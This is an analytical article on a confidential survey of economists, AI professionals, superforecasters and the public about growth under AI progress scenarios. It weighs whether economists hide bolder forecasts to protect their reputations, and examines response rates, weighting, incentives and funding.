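| Slow | Does about half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | Writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help |
| Moderate | Does almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | Makes rapid improvements in fields such as solar cells, with human assistants | Do the dishes in any American home as fast as most people |
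| Rapid | Outperforms every human freelancer | Finishes years of research in days, weeks or months | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, faster than most people |

An ability counted only if AI could do the work about as reliably as a human professional and for no more than the professional's salary. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, so a respondent could expect both rapid AI progress and little economic growth without contradiction.

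Respondents estimated the chance that an expert panel would pick each scenario as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. As with LEAP's question about AGI, their answers partly depend on how quickly they expect experts to recognise progress. They then forecast economic growth, both overall and if each scenario came true.

### What respondents could gain or lose

The researchers paid economists and AI professionals $100 an hour for five to ten hours of work, whatever they forecast. Superforecasters got $60 an hour, and members of the public got a flat $30 or $40. The best explanations also won prizes, including ten of $500 for the economists and AI professionals. Averaged over the 147 who finished the survey, those ten prizes come to about $34 per person, which is unlikely to have distorted the answers much. The pay did not reward accuracy, so respondents had no financial reason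 to take special care over their numbers, but it also gave them no reason to lean toward high or low growth.

The answers were confidential but not anonymous. Karger and colleagues published examples of respondents' explanations under labels such as "Economist" instead of names, so an economist's department would not easily learn what she had written. But the researchers, several of whom are academic economists, knew who had given which answers.

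The researchers also emailed economists, AI professionals and superforecasters whose answers looked inconsistent or unusual. For example, a forecast could prompt an email if it put AI's effect in the opposite direction from what more than 85% of participants expected. Respondents could keep their answers, but such an email could still push them toward the majority view. Any such push was probably small. These checks, which also removed some contradictory answers, left the economists' overall growth forecast at 2.5% and lowered their forecast for 2030 under rapid progress from 3.5% to 3.3%.

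At least some economists felt free to give strange answers. One put the risk of a catastrophic outcome by 2050 at 10% or more, and so entered −100% growth as the low end of the forecast. The same economist entered 20% growth for the best case, "material utopia for all". Someone afraid of looking like a crank would probably not have written this, even if only a few researchers would read it.

### What the groups forecast

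The table gives each group's average probability of rapid progress and its median forecasts of annual growth. The last column shows the range of the middle half of each group's forecasts for the late 2040s under rapid progress.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Growth, 2045–2049, after rapid progress | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.0–4.5% |
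| AI professionals | 16.1% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 3.1–10.0% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 2.6–5.0% |
| Public | 18.1% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 3.1–7.0% |

The near-identical forecasts for 2025–2029 are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. The five years had already begun when respondents answered, which limited how far the average could move. For example, if growth is 2% in the first two years, it has to average about 7% over the other three for the five-year average to reach 5%. Respondents also saw a chart of past growth, which had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied on it too heavily. Members of the public have no professional reputation to protect, yet they gave almost the same number as the economists, perhaps because many started from the chart.

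The forecasts for the late 2040s are a better test. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median AI professional expected growth 1.8 percentage points higher than the median economist, a difference in the direction both charges predict. But the two groups' forecasts overlap a lot. A quarter of the AI professionals forecast 3.1% or less, below the median economist's forecast, and another quarter forecast 10% or more. The samples were also small. The 95% confidence interval for the median is 3.0% to 4.0% for economists and 3.5% to 7.0% for AI professionals, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

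The survey also asked for ranges. For the late 2040s, the median economist put only a 10% chance on growth above 5%, so the ranges give no sign that most economists secretly expect explosive growth.

Most AI professionals didn't expect explosive growth either. Even assuming rapid progress, only 36% forecast growth of 5% or more for 2025–2029, compared with 23% of economists and 29% of superforecasters. No group's median came close to the 30% growth that some writers on AI have discussed.

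Economists were not the most cautious group on every question. In early 2025, 62.6% of American adults were working or looking for work. The median economist expected this share to fall to 58.3% by 2050, compared with 60.0% for AI professionals and about 62% in the Congressional Budget Office's projections. Ageing explains part of the expected fall, but economists who wanted to stay close to the accepted view would have answered closer to 62%. Before the researchers weighted the economists' answers to make them more representative, their median was 60.0%, the same as the AI professionals' figure, so the gap between the two groups is less certain than the gap between economists and the official projection.

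### Disagreement about growth rather than AI

Economists and AI professionals gave rapid AI progress nearly the same chance, so different expectations of AI can't explain much of the gap in their growth forecasts. In a rough calculation that weights each group's median growth forecasts by its average scenario probabilities, the economists' forecast for the late 2040s would rise by only about 0.02 percentage points if they adopted the AI professionals' probabilities. It would rise by about one point if they instead adopted the AI professionals' growth forecasts for each scenario.

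Karger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by splitting up the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029. About 84% came from individual economists' uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen. Cunningham, the economist at METR, had argued that the disagreement was mainly about how fast AI would improve. He may still be partly right, because two people who assumed "rapid progress" could have imagined quite different AI.

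LEAP ran a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and the results support the same reading. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, but also forecast growth of 2.5% for 2025–2029. This suggests that economists can become much more optimistic about AI without raising their growth forecasts for the next few years, although it doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, because the economists on LEAP's panel were different people.

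LEAP also surveyed computer scientists, and counted them separately from AI professionals, who work at AI companies or on AI policy. Assuming rapid progress, the median computer scientist forecast growth of 5.0% for 2025–2029, compared with 4.0% for AI professionals and 3.0% for economists. For the late 2040s, the median forecasts were 6.0% for AI professionals, 5.5% for computer scientists and 4.0% for economists. If a financial stake in AI companies were the main reason for high forecasts, the computer scientists' forecasts would probably be closer to the economists'.

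Training explains this pattern better. Economists learn to ask how long firms take to reorganise around a new technology, and many wrote about this in the survey. One pointed out that the median manufacturing company took 50 years to switch to electricity. This economist didn't expect AI to take that long, but still expected no dramatic change within five years. Someone who works on improving AI sees how quickly it gets better, and may think less about how slowly hospitals and insurance companies change.

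Training can affect what people believe as well as what they say. An economics department might reward students who reason from past technologies and discourage those who don't, until nearly everyone who stays sincerely expects slow change. Confidential answers would not reveal that kind of pressure.

### What a concern for reputation would predict

If economists lower their public forecasts to protect their reputations, they should forecast faster growth in private, and at first glance they do. The economists' median forecast of 2.5% growth for 2025–2029 was higher than eight of the nine forecasts from public bodies, companies and surveys that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Those eight ranged from 1.9% to 2.1%. The ninth, at 2.8%, came from the White House budget office, and a government has its own reasons to predict healthy growth.

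But one of the eight, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, doesn't attach names to its forecasts either, though its members may submit their public numbers anyway. The researchers behind the AI survey also looked mainly for economists who had written about AI, growth or technology, and such economists may sincerely expect faster growth than the typical bank economist. The half-point difference is therefore poor evidence that economists are hiding their real views. Even if candour explained all of it, economists would still be far from predicting transformation.

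Public statements and private survey answers differ more on the AI side. In 2025, Amodei suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. The median AI professional in the survey expected 8% unemployment in 2050, even after rapid AI progress. Exaggeration may not explain this gap, since Amodei said only "could" and a chief executive can honestly disagree with engineers and policy researchers. Still, signs that AI leaders exaggerate in public are easier to find in this survey than signs that economists hold radical views in private.

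Although the groups gave similar answers, reputation could still affect what people say in public. If economists and AI executives both adjust their public forecasts to suit their audiences, their private forecasts should be closer together than their public ones, and this survey is consistent with that. But measuring the effect would require comparing public and private forecasts by the same people, and very few of the famous economists and company executives who are most vocal in the public debate took part in the survey.

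Reputation also poorly explains the gap that remained in private. Fear of public embarrassment should affect answers published without names much less, yet the economists still forecast 1.8 points less growth after rapid progress than the AI professionals did. Some economists may have worried about what the researchers would think, or repeated a position they had already taken in public, but the simplest explanation is that most of them believed their forecasts.

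### Economists who vote by name

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago asks a panel of leading American economists whether they agree with statements about policy and the economy, and publishes each member's answer by name. In 2025, it asked the panel whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues, most panellists agreed on the direction of AI's effect on productivity but were uncertain how large the effects would be.

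In the confidential survey, economists expected AI to raise growth and gave wide ranges, particularly for rapid progress. Their numerical forecasts were similar to the public votes. If many economists privately expected a transformation but were afraid to say so, the confidential forecasts should have been much more radical.

This comparison can't detect a moderate amount of shading. "Uncertain" is a safe public answer, and an economist could choose it whether she privately expected growth of 3% or 10%. The Clark Center panel also voted on a different question from the one in the confidential survey. The researchers invited the panel's members to take the survey, but only two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from the "well-known" category, which included the panel and Nobel laureates. The comparison is therefore mostly between well-known economists and less prominent ones.

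A better test would be to ask the panel's members for a growth forecast and randomly choose which of them must answer publicly. If those who answered publicly gave lower forecasts, concern about reputation would be the likely cause, because random assignment would make the two groups otherwise similar.

The joint statement of July 2026 warned that AI could transform the economy more than the industrial revolution did. A few months earlier, the median economist in the confidential survey had expected growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s, even after rapid AI progress. The statement's signatories were self-selected and said only that such a transformation was possible. But if economists mainly feared sounding too excited, one would expect the public statement to be more cautious than the confidential survey.

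### Who answered

The researchers contacted 4,866 economists and AI professionals, and only 3% completed the survey, compared with 70% of the superforecasters and 29% of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. An economist who thinks transformative AI is a silly subject would have little reason to spend that long on the survey, as would an AI engineer who thinks economists have nothing useful to say about AI. The people with the most extreme views on each side may therefore be missing, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

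The economists who took part were also younger, less published and more likely to live in Europe than those invited. Only 26% had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57% of those invited, and 37% had published in a top five journal, compared with 56%. To correct for this, Karger and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented groups, based on experience and continent. They could not correct for how interested people were in AI.

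The correction is weak evidence against the idea that younger economists suppress bold views until they have tenure. It gave more weight to experienced and North American economists, which lowered the forecast for growth in the late 2040s under rapid AI progress from 4.0% to 3.5%. If younger economists were holding back, we would expect the forecast to rise. But the correction also changed the mix of continents, so experience may not explain the lower figure. And it moved the workforce forecast toward a larger fall, which is a bolder prediction.

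Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the study. All groups expected growth near its recent trend, which doesn't look like the result a funder worried about AI risk would want. Funding can also influence a survey less obviously, by affecting which questions researchers ask and who agrees to answer them. But if the survey was biased toward alarming results, the low forecasts from most of the economists would be stronger evidence that economists sincerely expect modest effects.

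### When the forecasts can be checked

Unlike the earlier forecasts of AI benchmark scores, most of the survey's growth forecasts can't be checked yet. Karger and colleagues plan to compare the groups' accuracy as results come in. They asked for forecasts of growth during 2026 and of the leading AI company's revenue at the end of that year, so the first comparisons should be possible in early 2027. The forecasts for 2025–2029 can't be checked until 2030, and they won't show much about which group was right because the medians are almost identical. The largest disagreement is about growth in the late 2040s after rapid progress, and those forecasts can never be scored if AI doesn't reach the rapid scenario by 2030.
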